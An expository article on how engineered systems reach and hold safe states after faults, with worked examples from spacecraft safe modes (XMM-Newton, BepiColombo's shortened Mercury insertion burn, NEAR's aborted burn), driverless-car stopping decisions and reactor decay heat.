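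Active fault-tolerant control diagnoses the fault and then changes the controller or the parts it uses. An active design could keep only 50 metres clear while the brakes were working normally, and increase this to 90 when it detected the fault. That works if nothing is closer than 90 metres at the time. The car 60 metres from the obstacle needs some other way to slow down. If an electric parking brake could raise the total braking to 4 m/s², the car would need exactly 60 metres to stop and would just avoid the obstacle. But if it spent half a second braking at half strength before the computer applied the parking brake, it would need 63.6 metres and hit the obstacle.

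Designers therefore have to weigh the performance lost to caution in everyday operation against the time diagnosis takes. Passive designs suit faults that do harm faster than a computer can identify them, while active designs, provided the diagnosis is right, suit faults that develop slowly or are too varied for one controller to handle.

*On Attitude Recovery of Spacecraft using Nonlinear Control* (Tafazoli, 2005) presents a controller designed to steady a spacecraft after a thruster misfire, a wheel malfunction or a collision with a micrometeorite. The design is close to the passive approach, since it uses the same control method for all three. Tafazoli proved only local stability for a flexible spacecraft, which means that the spacecraft has to start close enough to the right orientation and rate of turn. Tafazoli relied on simulations to test how well the controller coped with errors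 in the model.

"Passive" and "active" mean different things for fault-tolerant control than they do for safe states. A passive safe state persists with nothing running, while passive fault-tolerant control needs its controller to run all the time. An aircraft flying under a passive fault-tolerant controller is still in an actively maintained safe state, because it would fall if the controller stopped. A car with active fault-tolerant control could diagnose a brake fault, change how it brakes and end up parked on level ground, which is a passive safe state.

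### What the guarantee depends on

All these guarantees are mathematical proofs about a model of the machine. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that experts at a seminar on the subject considered such proofs "context-dependent" rather than absolute. The F-16's small overshoots and the drone's 20 collisions both happened because the model differed from the real or simulated world.

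Designers can allow for some of that difference. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a set is invariant for every value of the uncertain quantities within an assumed range. If the car's braking could be anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s², the designer would plan for 4 and keep 60 metres clear. That may cover a damp road, but not a fault that cuts the braking to 2.5. Berrueta and colleagues' proof has a similar limit. It holds as long as wind, slippery ground and inaccuracies in the model together can't increase the error at the edge of the set faster than the backup controller reduces it.

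The monitor also needs the machine's position. Abdi and colleagues assume that faults never alter the sensor readings, which makes the analysis manageable but leaves out a common kind of fault. Small, known errors are easier to handle, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to machines that can only estimate their own state. If the car's distance reading could be wrong by 3 metres and its speed reading by 0.5 m/s, the distance reading would have to be at least 55.3 metres to guarantee that the car could stop in time. This kind of margin doesn't help if a sensor freezes and keeps showing a clear road.

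The backup may also share a broken part with the controller it is replacing. Simplex can overrule a bad command from the complex controller, but both controllers use the same brakes. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore asks designers to report which sensors the backup relies on, how much control it has, the longest delay it can tolerate and the set of conditions in which it can stop. Designers also need to update that set after a fault, because a monitor that still assumes full braking would treat the car 60 metres away as recoverable and leave the complex controller in charge.

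## Spacecraft safe mode, step by step

The car's backup controller has nothing left to do once the car has stopped, but a spacecraft's safe mode has to interrupt whatever the spacecraft was doing, turn it to face the Sun, and keep it alive for days without help. Morgan describes the general-purpose response that most JPL spacecraft carry for this. The details and order vary between missions, but the steps are generally as follows.

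### From the fault to the wait

The software first stops the running command sequence. A spacecraft spends much of its time running lists of timed commands that controllers sent in advance. If the list kept running, the next command might switch an instrument back on or turn the solar panels away from the Sun. The software doesn't restart an ordinary sequence by itself after cancelling it, so people have to decide where to resume.

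Next it switches off everything the spacecraft can survive without, which usually includes the scientific instruments. It does this early because the battery may already be draining. If the voltage drops too far, the main computer loses power and can't run safe mode. JPL spacecraft therefore carry a separate under-voltage response, which sheds loads, isolates the faulty device and gets the essential hardware running again. A command sequence that turns on too many devices at once can also cause an under-voltage, even if no part is broken.

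The spacecraft then has to find the Sun, which takes only simple equipment. De Marco, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *XMM-Newton Reaction Wheel-Based Attitude Safe Mode*, describe this step in a new safe mode for XMM-Newton, an X-ray telescope that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in 1999. The satellite first stops any rotation. Its three Sun sensors each cover slightly more than half the sky and, in sunlight, produce electric currents that depend on the Sun's direction. If only a side sensor detects the Sun, the satellite turns until the main sensor, which faces the same way as the solar panels, detects it too.

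If none of the three sensors detects the Sun, the Sun may be in a small blind spot behind the satellite, or Earth may be blocking it. Onboard timers track the predicted eclipses. During an eclipse, the satellite stays still. At any other time, it turns steadily until the Sun comes into view. Once the main sensor detects the Sun, the satellite turns its panels towards it at no more than 90 degrees an hour, slowing down as it gets close.

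The essential heaters stay on throughout. Facing the Sun gives the spacecraft power, but it also heats one side while the shaded side can become extremely cold. On XMM-Newton, ground controllers normally operate many of the heaters. If they lose contact, mechanical thermostats take over without needing commands or software. Each thermostat has a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes.

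The spacecraft also switches to a low-gain antenna, which has a wide beam. Sun sensors give the direction of the Sun but not of Earth, and the main antenna's narrow beam would miss Earth if it were even slightly off target. From Saturn, Earth never appears more than about six degrees from the Sun, so a low-gain antenna pointed roughly at the Sun will also cover Earth. From Mars, the angle can exceed 40 degrees, so the beam must be much wider. A wide beam spreads the signal thinly, so the spacecraft has to send data slowly.

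The spacecraft uses that slow link to send data about its own condition. When Cassini entered safe mode in November 2010, it stopped sending science data and sent only engineering data, according to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*. Morgan says the data should be enough for a preliminary diagnosis and should let the team reconstruct the order in which the automatic responses ran. The spacecraft then waits, transmitting at times the ground can predict.

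### A power budget

Suppose a spacecraft's solar panels produce 600 watts when they face the Sun squarely, and safe mode reduces the load to 250 watts. If the panels point at an angle θ away from the Sun, their output falls to about 600 × cos θ watts. At 70 degrees they produce about 205 watts, so the spacecraft uses 45 watts more than it makes. A full battery holding 1,000 watt-hours could cover the difference for about 22 hours.

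The table compares this with the same spacecraft before it sheds any load, assuming that it normally uses 550 watts.

| Angle between panels and Sun | Panel output | Battery life at 250 W | Battery life at 550 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 600 W | no limit | no limit |
| 60° | 300 W | no limit | 4 hours |
| 70° | 205 W | 22 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 80° | 104 W | 6.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 90° | 0 W | 4 hours | 1.8 hours |

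At 70 degrees, switching off the non-essential loads extends battery life from under three hours to almost a day. That may be long enough for the software to find the Sun, or for controllers to notice the silence. These times assume a new, fully charged battery. An old battery holds less, and the fault may already have drained it; with the non-essential loads off, a half-full battery would last 11 hours.

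With a 250-watt load, the panels can point up to 65.4 degrees away from the Sun before the battery starts to drain. The battery hardly helps over a long wait, because 1,000 watt-hours spread over 14 days is only 3 watts, enough for the panels to point about a third of a degree further away. This is why NASA's definition of a safe state requires the spacecraft to generate more power than it uses.

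An orbiting spacecraft also spends time in shadow. If a planet blocks the Sun for 40 minutes of every two-hour orbit, average output drops to 400 watts at best, and the largest tolerable angle falls to about 51 degrees. The battery has to supply 167 watt-hours during each pass through the shadow and recharge afterwards.

### Fourteen days and one more fault

A contact schedule helps explain JPL's typical figure of 14 days, which appears in the rules that NASA has collected. Suppose controllers hear from a spacecraft every three days and it enters safe mode just after a contact. They will have four more chances to reach it within 14 days, on days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Even if ground equipment failed on the first three, they would still have two days left after the fourth. The time needed is shorter for a satellite that is monitored constantly and longer for one that is contacted only every two weeks.

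The 14-day rule covers only how long the spacecraft must survive without commands. Safe mode can last much longer once controllers are in touch and can adjust the temperature, pointing or power. MAVEN's three months in safe mode in 2022 were therefore consistent with the rule.

JPL's rule that the spacecraft should survive a further fault while it waits is easiest to meet when all the spares are still available. If one receiver has broken and the spacecraft is using its only spare, losing that one too could end the mission. Designers can reduce the risk by making the safe state depend on as few parts as possible. For example, a spacecraft that needs only a Sun sensor to hold its direction can still do so if the camera it normally uses to navigate by the stars fails.

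Even a normal restart, which NASA calls a nominal boot, puts the spacecraft in a safe state with some capabilities deliberately off. If restarts keep failing, the software falls back to a minimal boot, which doesn't use risky resources such as the file system. This limits what the spacecraft can do, but fewer things can prevent it from starting.

### What 240 safe modes show

In 2018, Travis Imken of JPL and his colleagues published an analysis of 240 safe-mode events on 21 spacecraft. They collected the records from JPL, two other NASA centres and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The oldest mission, Galileo, launched towards Jupiter in 1989. The records give the date and cause of each event, and how the recovery went. The causes fall into five groups: hardware, software, operations, the space environment and unknown.

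Imken then worked with two researchers at Georgia Tech on further models of the same data. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted Weibull distributions, which engineers often use to describe how long things last before they fail. The probability that an event has happened by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β].

The scale θ is the time by which about 63% of the events have happened. The shape β determines how the risk changes over time. The risk is constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1.

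| | Shape β | Scale θ | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between safe modes | 0.867 | 227.9 days | 245 days | 149 days |
| Recovery time | 1.144 | 59.0 hours | 56 hours | 43 hours |

The fitted curve gives a 59% chance that a spacecraft will enter safe mode again within 200 days of the last entry, and an 80% chance within 400. About 72% of recoveries finish within three days.

These intervals matter for spacecraft with electric engines, which push so gently that they have to run for weeks or months at a time. Safe mode usually switches the engines off. Gereshes' blog post *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* used the fitted distributions to simulate a one-year flight to Venus with the engine running throughout. The most likely number of interruptions was one, and two were more likely than none. Pujari and colleagues add that missing thrust at some points in a journey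 can lengthen it by more than the time lost.

The shape parameter for the time between safe modes is below 1, which means the risk of another safe mode falls as time passes since the last one. The formula gives a risk of about 0.58% a day after ten days and 0.35% a day after 400. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, connects this with "infant mortality", the engineers' term for early failures that become less frequent over time. That could be right, for instance if operators sometimes restart a spacecraft before they have fixed the cause.

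The risk could also appear to fall because some spacecraft have more trouble than others. Mixing a few troublesome spacecraft with many reliable ones produces a falling risk even if each one's own risk never changes. The analysis treats all 21 as one population, but they seem to differ a good deal. One Mars mission in the database averaged 186 days between safe modes, while a mission with electric engines averaged 276. According to JPL, Cassini's safe mode in November 2010 was only its second in more than six years at Saturn. An average of 245 days between safe modes would suggest about nine in that time.

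### What the records leave out

Pujari reports that only about 180 of the intervals and 120 of the recovery times were usable. Nearly every mission has at least one event with an incomplete recovery record. The recorded recovery times are usually longer than the actual recoveries, because few teams wrote down exactly when a recovery ended. The analysis also excludes safe modes that follow directly from an earlier one, as happened to TESS after its botched restart in April 2024.

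The models don't account for periods without a safe mode that were still going on when a mission ended or when Imken's team collected the data. Leaving these periods out makes the average interval between safe modes too short, and so does treating them as if a safe mode had ended them. The true average is therefore probably longer than 245 days.

The data also depend on which spacecraft were included. NASA led all 21 missions, and the records for the landers cover only the flight to Mars. Lewis and Hitomi, two satellites whose safe modes failed, are missing because they orbited Earth. Only spacecraft that recovered have a recovery time, so the data are of little use for estimating how often safe mode fails to save a spacecraft.

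They are also of little use for predicting very long holds. Pujari and colleagues found that a combination of two Weibull curves described recovery times better than one, because about one recovery in twenty took around nine days. But under both versions, very long recoveries are almost impossible. The single curve gives odds of about 1 in 1,500 that a recovery will take more than 14 days, and it effectively rules out a hold as long as MAVEN's. It describes ordinary recoveries reasonably well, but it is unsuitable for deciding how much fuel to reserve for a very long one.

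### Is 4% of operating time lost?

Amini, Chien and colleagues (2019) write in *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* that safe modes block 4% of normal spaceflight operations, citing the 2018 study. They call this a lower bound because other faults interrupt work without causing a safe mode, as happened when Sentinel-1B stopped its burns.

The averages from the same database suggest a smaller loss. In their simulations, Pujari and colleagues assume that radio contact occurs every three days and that restoring normal operations takes 12 hours. A spacecraft that stops at a random moment would therefore wait a day and a half, on average, before anyone finds out. Adding this wait and the 12 hours to the mean recovery time of 56 hours gives about 4.3 days per safe mode. With one safe mode every 245 days, that is slightly under 2% of operating time.

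Their simulations did produce losses of 3.7% to 3.9% for a six-year Mars mission, or 82 to 85 days, but those figures are near the worst case: 99.7% of the simulated missions lost less. The 2018 study used an earlier version of the same simulation, so the 4% may also have begun as a near-worst case that later readers took for an average. A mission planner deciding how much spare time to allow might well want that number, but 1% to 2% fits the data better as the typical loss.

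The difference affects how much time better software could save. Amini and colleagues estimate that spacecraft able to diagnose their own faults and change their own plans could avoid about half of all safe modes. If spacecraft lose 4% of their time to safe mode, each would gain an extra week of work a year. If they lose under 2%, the gain is closer to three days. The estimate comes from sorting past events, not from a flight test, and the paper argues for adopting the technology. Another argument for it is that engineers at JPL have since described their current approach to fault protection as unsustainable if spacecraft are to become more autonomous.

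### XMM-Newton's new safe mode

A safe mode may rely on assumptions that stop holding when a spacecraft operates for longer than planned. XMM-Newton's designers gave it enough fuel for about ten years, and its original safe mode depends on that fuel. When separate detection electronics find a pointing error, they take control away from the attitude computer, and another set of electronics fires thrusters to turn the satellite towards the Sun. By 2025 the satellite had been working for 25 years. De Marco and colleagues conservatively estimate that the fuel will last until after 2034, but ESA would like to keep the telescope operating until its successor launches.

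The flight team therefore designed a safe mode that turns the satellite with its reaction wheels alone. They started from software for INTEGRAL, a similarly designed gamma-ray telescope that had already flown for three years without using propellant. XMM-Newton's central computer had no room for the new program, so they first had to open up areas of memory that the original software never used.

Without thrusters, the satellite can only exchange rotation with its wheels. A person on a swivel chair who speeds up a spinning bicycle wheel will turn the other way, because the total angular momentum, or quantity of rotation, stays the same. The software uses this to calculate what the wheels should do:

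new wheel momentum = present wheel momentum + present satellite momentum − desired satellite momentum.

The Sun sensors supply the desired rotation. The central computer works out the wheel momentum and sends it to the attitude computer, which commands the wheels. Every four seconds the software checks whether the wheels have reached the right speed. If they haven't after two minutes, it tries again, up to four times. If those attempts fail, it assumes a unit is faulty, switches to the other attitude computer and another set of rotation sensors, and starts over. Starting over on different hardware is one way to meet the rule about surviving a further fault.

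The team wrote a trial version in JavaScript and ran it on their operations simulator. A contractor then rewrote it in Ada, the language of the onboard software, and the team repeated the tests. In one test, they switched off the wheel that held the most momentum. Its rotation passed to the other wheels and then to the satellite, which began to swing until the detection electronics triggered the new safe mode. The software restored the failed wheel by turning it off and on again, and the satellite was pointing directly at the Sun about 35 minutes later. This was a fairly easy test, since the satellite started only about 20 degrees off on two axes and plenty of sunlight still reached its panels. Other tests showed that the satellite could recover with three wheels if the fourth had failed permanently.

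In the new mode, the wheels have to absorb the momentum that sunlight gradually adds by pressing on the satellite, and each wheel can hold only a limited amount. They can't remove the excess themselves, as thrusters can. While it waits, the satellite can turn around the line to the Sun at 10 degrees an hour to help balance the load on the wheels. How long it can wait may then depend on the wheels' remaining capacity instead of the fuel.

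The new wheel mode also relies on more equipment than the old thruster mode. It needs a central computer, an attitude computer and at least three wheels, while the thruster mode runs on its own electronics and works without the attitude computer. Earlier software updates to the central computer disappear whenever it halts, loses power or hands over to its spare. If the same is true of the new safe mode, a restart would erase it, and controllers would have to send it again. That is a good reason to keep the old mode ready while there is fuel for it. In May 2025, the team had not yet decided when to switch.

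## When stopping part-way is the danger

The XMM-Newton telescope can go into safe mode at almost any moment, because it usually loses only observations when it stops. Other activities are harder to interrupt safely. For example, a lorry driver who hears a grinding noise before a level crossing should stop, but one who hears it halfway across should keep going until the lorry is clear of the rails.

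BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury by ESA and the Japanese space agency JAXA, faced both situations in autumn 2026. On 3 September it dropped the module that had carried it through the inner Solar System. According to ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success*, the rest of the spacecraft then entered safe mode, adjusted its orientation, reconfigured itself and reported to Earth. It had nothing urgent to do, so this was a sensible way to adjust to its new configuration. On 21 November it entered safe mode again, partway through the engine burn meant to put it into a stable orbit around Mercury.

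### Events that have to be finished

Under NASA's Ames rules, a spacecraft that has a fault during a quiet cruise goes into its safe state and waits. If the fault happens during a time-critical activity, the response must restore whatever functions the spacecraft needs to finish the activity safely and on time. JPL has a similar rule for events that are essential to the mission's success and that people on the ground have no chance to help with.

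JPL's rule is only that fault protection "shall endeavor to ensure" completion. The softer wording is realistic, since no software can finish a burn after the only engine breaks. The aim is to get through the event despite a single fault, such as a computer restarting at the wrong moment. A spacecraft with several computers can ignore the one that went down and continue with the others, but if it has only one, it may have to restart it during the event, which NASA calls the worst case. The NASA Marshall Space Flight Center version of the rule applies only where there is time for a restart. If a computer takes 90 seconds to restart and a lander is 60 seconds from the ground, the designers need another solution.

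A little arithmetic shows when an alarm should interrupt a critical event. Suppose that stopping costs the mission S whether or not the alarm is genuine. Continuing costs F if the alarm is genuine and nothing if it is false, and the chance that it is genuine is p. Continuing is then the better bet when

pF < S.

If stopping does a tenth as much harm as the fault would, the computer should stop only when the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being real. If missing the event would lose the mission as surely as the fault would, S equals F, and even a near-certain alarm doesn't justify stopping. The calculation is crude because a spacecraft with a real fault may still complete part of the event, but that possibility is another reason to continue.

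### BepiColombo's short burn

At 17:51 Central European Time on 21 November, BepiColombo turned to face the right way for its burn, which broke radio contact with Earth, as planned (Parsonson, 2026, *BepiColombo Enters Orbit Around Mercury Despite “Software Glitch”*). At 19:24, about 635 kilometres above Mercury, it began firing four thrusters to slow down. The burn was due to last 37 minutes, and nobody on Earth could watch it or intervene.

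When the signal came back, controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode. *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the spacecraft had stopped the burn by itself after about 77% of the planned change in velocity. If the thrust was steady, the engines ran for about 28 of the 37 minutes. Controllers then had to work out from tracking data whether Mercury had captured the spacecraft. At about midnight UTC, more than five and a half hours after the burn began, they confirmed that it had.

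ESA and Airbus, the spacecraft's lead builder, traced the interruption to a software fault. According to CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey*, the fault was in the software for attitude guidance and thruster control, and the investigation is continuing. Nothing published so far suggests that a thruster had failed, so the spacecraft could probably have finished the burn if the software had not stopped it.

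ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) records that the result was a 75-hour orbit instead of a 58-hour one. By Kepler's third law, which relates the time an orbit takes to its size, it is about 19% longer from end to end than planned. ESA has adapted the later burns to the new orbit and needs no extra ones.

The software fault is harder to deal with. Ignacio Tanco, who heads ESA's missions to the inner Solar System, told a briefing on 27 November that his team first considered a software patch, according to Crónica's *BepiColombo afronta una fase clave en su misión de exploración de Mercurio* (2026). A patch has to pass several levels of checks before controllers can send it, and activating it requires restarting the onboard computer. There wasn't enough time before the spacecraft's next critical event, so the team is working around the fault and will reconsider a patch afterwards. The fault stays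 in the software in the meantime, but the team avoids rushing a patch that could introduce another.

That next event is the separation of the mission's two orbiters, ESA's Mercury Planetary Orbiter (MPO) and JAXA's Mio. No safe mode can reverse the separation once it has happened. As of 2 December, it was still planned for 9 December, or 10 December in Japan. Tanco compared it to launching a new spacecraft, because Mio will have to operate alone for the first time and MPO's electrical and thermal systems will change considerably.

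### Why 77% was enough

A spacecraft passing a planet stays in orbit only if it is moving slower than the planet's escape speed, which at 635 kilometres above Mercury is about 3.79 kilometres per second. Gravity speeds up an approaching spacecraft, so one that had a speed v∞ relative to Mercury while still far away passes at a speed v given by

v² = v²(escape) + v∞².

The spacecraft has to slow from v to below the escape speed to enter any orbit. To enter a 58-hour orbit, it has to slow to about 3.68 kilometres per second. The table shows how much braking this takes for different arrival speeds, treating the burn as a single instant push at 635 kilometres.

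| Speed far from Mercury | Braking needed for any orbit | Braking needed for a 58-hour orbit | Share of the burn needed for capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/s | 0 m/s | 102 m/s | 0% |
| 1 km/s | 130 m/s | 232 m/s | 56% |
| 2 km/s | 496 m/s | 598 m/s | 83% |
| 3 km/s | 1,045 m/s | 1,146 m/s | 91% |

If the burn stopped at 77%, the spacecraft that approached at 1 km/s would still enter orbit, but the ones that approached at 2 or 3 km/s would fly past Mercury after using most of the fuel meant for the burn.

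BepiColombo arrived even more gently than the first row suggests. Clubic's *BepiColombo a écourté son freinage mais orbite autour de Mercure* explains that ESA had spent eight years slowing it with electric engines and nine flybys of Earth, Venus and Mercury. By November 2026 it was moving slowly enough for Mercury's gravity to capture it before the burn. Engineers call this weak stability capture, and BepiColombo was the first spacecraft to use it to enter orbit around another planet. Frank Budnik, who manages the mission's flight dynamics, said that the capture lasts several orbits but is only temporary. The Sun's gravity can pull the spacecraft away, so the burn was meant to make the orbit stable.

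The thrusters are fairly weak, which fits this account. ESA reports that in a test on 24 September, the axial thrusters changed the spacecraft's speed by 11.4 metres per second in 8 minutes and 42 seconds. At that rate, the full 37 minutes would provide about 48 metres per second, less than half of what the first row of the table requires. A change that small would be enough only if Mercury had already loosely captured the spacecraft.

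A partial burn was useful from the first minute, because BepiColombo did not need a minimum amount of braking before Mercury could hold it. Even if the thrusters had never fired, controllers would probably have had several days to try again.

ESA had also divided the braking into many short burns, mainly to save fuel. Braking works best close to the planet, and during a single burn of several hours the spacecraft would have moved far away with its engines still running. After each burn, Budnik's team measures the actual orbit and calculates the next burn from it, so later burns can make up for a shortfall in an earlier one.

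This flexibility added years to the journey. An electrical fault in April 2024 reduced the power available to the electric engines and added another 11 months. A faster route would have meant less time exposed to such faults, but it would have depended much more on a single burn.

### NEAR's aborted burn

NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft (NEAR) had less margin for a partial burn. On 20 December 1998, it was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes, speeding up by 650 metres per second to catch up with the asteroid Eros. The engine shut down a fraction of a second after it started. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the investigating board's report, describes what followed.

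The software checked whether the engine was pushing the spacecraft sideways. It averaged four accelerometer readings, taken over about a twenty-fifth of a second, and aborted the burn if the result exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared. The normal jolt of the engine starting probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared. A similar jolt had shown up in July 1997, the only other time the engine had fired in space, but the team hadn't realised what it meant.

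The abort put NEAR into safe mode as designed. After a normal burn, a list of commands would have closed the fuel tanks, returned control of the spacecraft's orientation to its reaction wheels, and selected the smaller thrusters for removing excess momentum from the wheels. The list for an aborted burn was missing a command. NEAR began turning 19 degrees to its safe orientation, using thrusters instead of wheels, and then lost control of its orientation. It lost contact with Earth 37 seconds after the abort and did not regain it for 27 hours.

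During that time NEAR fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. Its solar panels often faced the wrong way, and the voltage fell from its usual 33 volts to as low as 24.3. The power system switched off the data recorder to save the battery, which erased the detailed record of what was happening. NEAR eventually steadied itself in its most basic safe mode, facing the Sun and rotating once every three hours.

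The team had loaded a backup burn for the next day, in case the first one failed and they could fix the problem within 24 hours. But NEAR was silent for 27 hours, so they could not use the backup. The spacecraft flew past Eros on 23 December, taking more than 1,000 pictures, and a successful burn on 3 January 1999 put it on course to return. It was due to begin orbiting the asteroid in February 2000, 13 months late, with about a third of the fuel it would otherwise have had left. That was enough for the original mission, with little or no margin.

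Much of this damage came from the failed transition to safe mode. If NEAR had stopped the burn, turned towards the Sun and waited, it would still have missed that day's burn, but it would have kept most of the 29 kilograms of fuel and might have been able to use the backup the next day. Designers therefore have to test both the safe state and the route into it from each critical event. At the start of a burn, a spacecraft may have its fuel tanks open, its larger thrusters selected and its wheels out of use, and the abort commands have to reverse all of this.

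Hoffman and colleagues found weaknesses in how the team had prepared those commands. Between the 1997 burn and this one, the team had adopted a new tool for writing command lists and had to transfer some older lists by hand. The last internal review of the commands, on 7 December, did not include the spacecraft's system engineer. An outside board had reviewed the mission's readiness in October and judged it to be going well. The board raised ten issues, and the team responded to all of them.

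Even so, the missing command doesn't explain the whole 27 hours. In more than 128 simulations that the board ran on ground copies of NEAR's processors, the fault protection quickly brought the spacecraft under control. The board could explain roughly the first 47 minutes after the abort, but it never found out why the real spacecraft took so much longer to recover. It found software errors that could have prolonged the trouble and no evidence of a hardware fault. The automatic responses kept the battery from draining completely, but they may also have prolonged the recovery.

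### Where a driverless car should stop

A driverless car can usually stop within seconds, so it has less need than a spacecraft to finish what it is doing. The difficulty is deciding where to stop. SAE International, an engineering association, calls the target a minimal risk condition, which its standard J3016 describes as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4 and above on the standard's scale of driving automation, the car must be able to reach this condition without a human driver.

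The standard allows the car to stop in its lane, pull out of traffic or drive back to its depot, depending on what has gone wrong. "Minimal" therefore means the lowest risk the car can still reach, which may be quite high. On a motorway, a car that can still steer could stop more safely on the hard shoulder, if there is one, but if the steering has failed, stopping in a live lane might be the only option.

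Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but it was the wrong choice in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

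Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but with a person underneath the car, the only acceptable minimal risk condition was to stay where it was. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain still after a collision like this one.

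The car had already stopped in a safe place, but its software moved it again because it had misclassified what happened. A car's assessment of a collision is less reliable just after the impact, since its sensors may be damaged or the object may be out of their view. Staying still is therefore a better default after a collision than after a fault such as a flat battery in one of the car's cameras.

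Staying still can also cause harm, particularly when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person at the company to confirm what to do. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

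Suppose 100 people answer requests from cars, taking 30 seconds over each, so together they can answer 200 a minute. On a normal day, with perhaps 20 requests a minute, cars hardly ever wait. If a power cut raises this to 300 a minute, the queue grows by 100 requests every minute. After ten minutes it contains 1,000 requests, and a car joining it will wait five minutes. That makes little difference if the car is in a parking bay, but a car stopped for that long in the middle of a junction can hold up a fire engine.

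Tests on one car at a time would not reveal the danger of many cars stopping at once. A stopping place may be acceptable when other traffic can flow around the car, but it becomes dangerous when the next junction is blocked too. Fleet designers have to ask how many vehicles the same event could stop and whether the people who help those vehicles could handle that many requests.

### Choosing between finishing, stopping and moving

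To finish a critical event, the computer needs reliable alarms during it. The NEAR board wanted to keep the alarm for sideways thrust, because a crooked engine could have sent the spacecraft the wrong way over the 15-minute burn. It concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the jolt at ignition, or at least filtered their readings more heavily or raised the limit for that moment. The alarm would then have protected almost the whole burn.

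Stopping immediately requires less information than moving somewhere safer, so it is attractive when the system has lost track of its surroundings. The designer still has to know that stopping there is acceptable. A delivery robot on a pavement can generally stop wherever it is, but one halfway across a road needs to reach the kerb if it can.

Moving to a better place demands the most of the system. It has to know that it can still steer and brake, that the way is clear, and that the new place is better than the present one. It also has to stay within its backup controller's recoverable set for the whole manoeuvre, because the fault may get worse on the way. If a vehicle can wait briefly without danger, it makes sense to stop, check these conditions, and then move if they hold. The Cruise car stopped before it moved, but its checks missed the person underneath it.

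Designers can also arrange to face this choice less often, including for software agents that someone might interrupt halfway through a task. One way is to put checks before the point where stopping becomes dangerous. For example, drivers should not enter a level crossing until there is room for the whole vehicle on the far side. Similarly, before BepiColombo dropped its transfer module, ESA controllers confirmed that the spacecraft and ground stations were ready while they could still call off the separation with little disruption.

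Another way is to divide a long critical event into steps that each end somewhere acceptable, as BepiColombo's short burns did. Some tasks, such as landing an aircraft, can't be divided like this. When a step has to be completed in one go, operators can at least practise what to do if it isn't. Between June and October 2026, ESA's team rehearsed every major step of the arrival at Mercury, with unexpected problems added, while also flying the real spacecraft.

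## What must keep running during a hold

Once a system has stopped somewhere acceptable, people can reasonably treat the emergency as over only if the safe state is passive, which can be hard to tell by looking. A parked car and a reactor that has just shut down both seem idle, but the reactor's fuel can melt within hours or days if its cooling stops.

Three questions help determine whether anything must keep running during a hold. Does energy stored in the system, or still arriving from outside, have to be removed? Do small disturbances build up while the system waits? Could somebody exploit it in the meantime? If all three answers are no, people can leave the system unattended. If any answer is yes, something has to keep working, such as a pump, a controller or a guard. For a freezer in a power cut, the answer to the first question is yes, because heat keeps leaking in. For a train on level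 track, all three answers are no, unless somebody can climb into the cab and release the brakes.

### Energy that still has to go somewhere

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction, so inserting them stops it within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay, and operators can't turn this decay heat off. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) puts it at 6 to 7% of a reactor's total power, which is 180 to 210 megawatts for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat.

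The fragments include hundreds of substances, some with half-lives of seconds and others of years. The short-lived ones soon disappear, so the heat falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If many atoms split at the same moment, the heat from their fragments falls roughly in proportion to t^−1.2, where t is the time since they split. A reactor that has been running for a time T contains fragments of every age up to T. Adding up their heat gives the Way–Wigner approximation:

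P/P₀ = 0.0622[t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2].

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before it shut down, and t is now the time since shutdown. Both times are in seconds. The second term reduces the result for a reactor that has run only briefly and so has built up fewer long-lived fragments.

After a year's operation, T is about 31.6 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, the two terms in the brackets are 0.194 and 0.032, so the decay heat is 0.0622 × 0.163, or about 1% of full power. The table gives the decay heat at later times for a 3,000-megawatt reactor, and how much water would have to boil away to absorb it, if the water is already at its boiling point at atmospheric pressure.

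| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 48 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 21 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW | 11 tonnes an hour |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW | 6 tonnes an hour |

Over the first day, the reactor gives off as much heat as it would in nine minutes at full power, enough to boil away nearly 700 tonnes of water.

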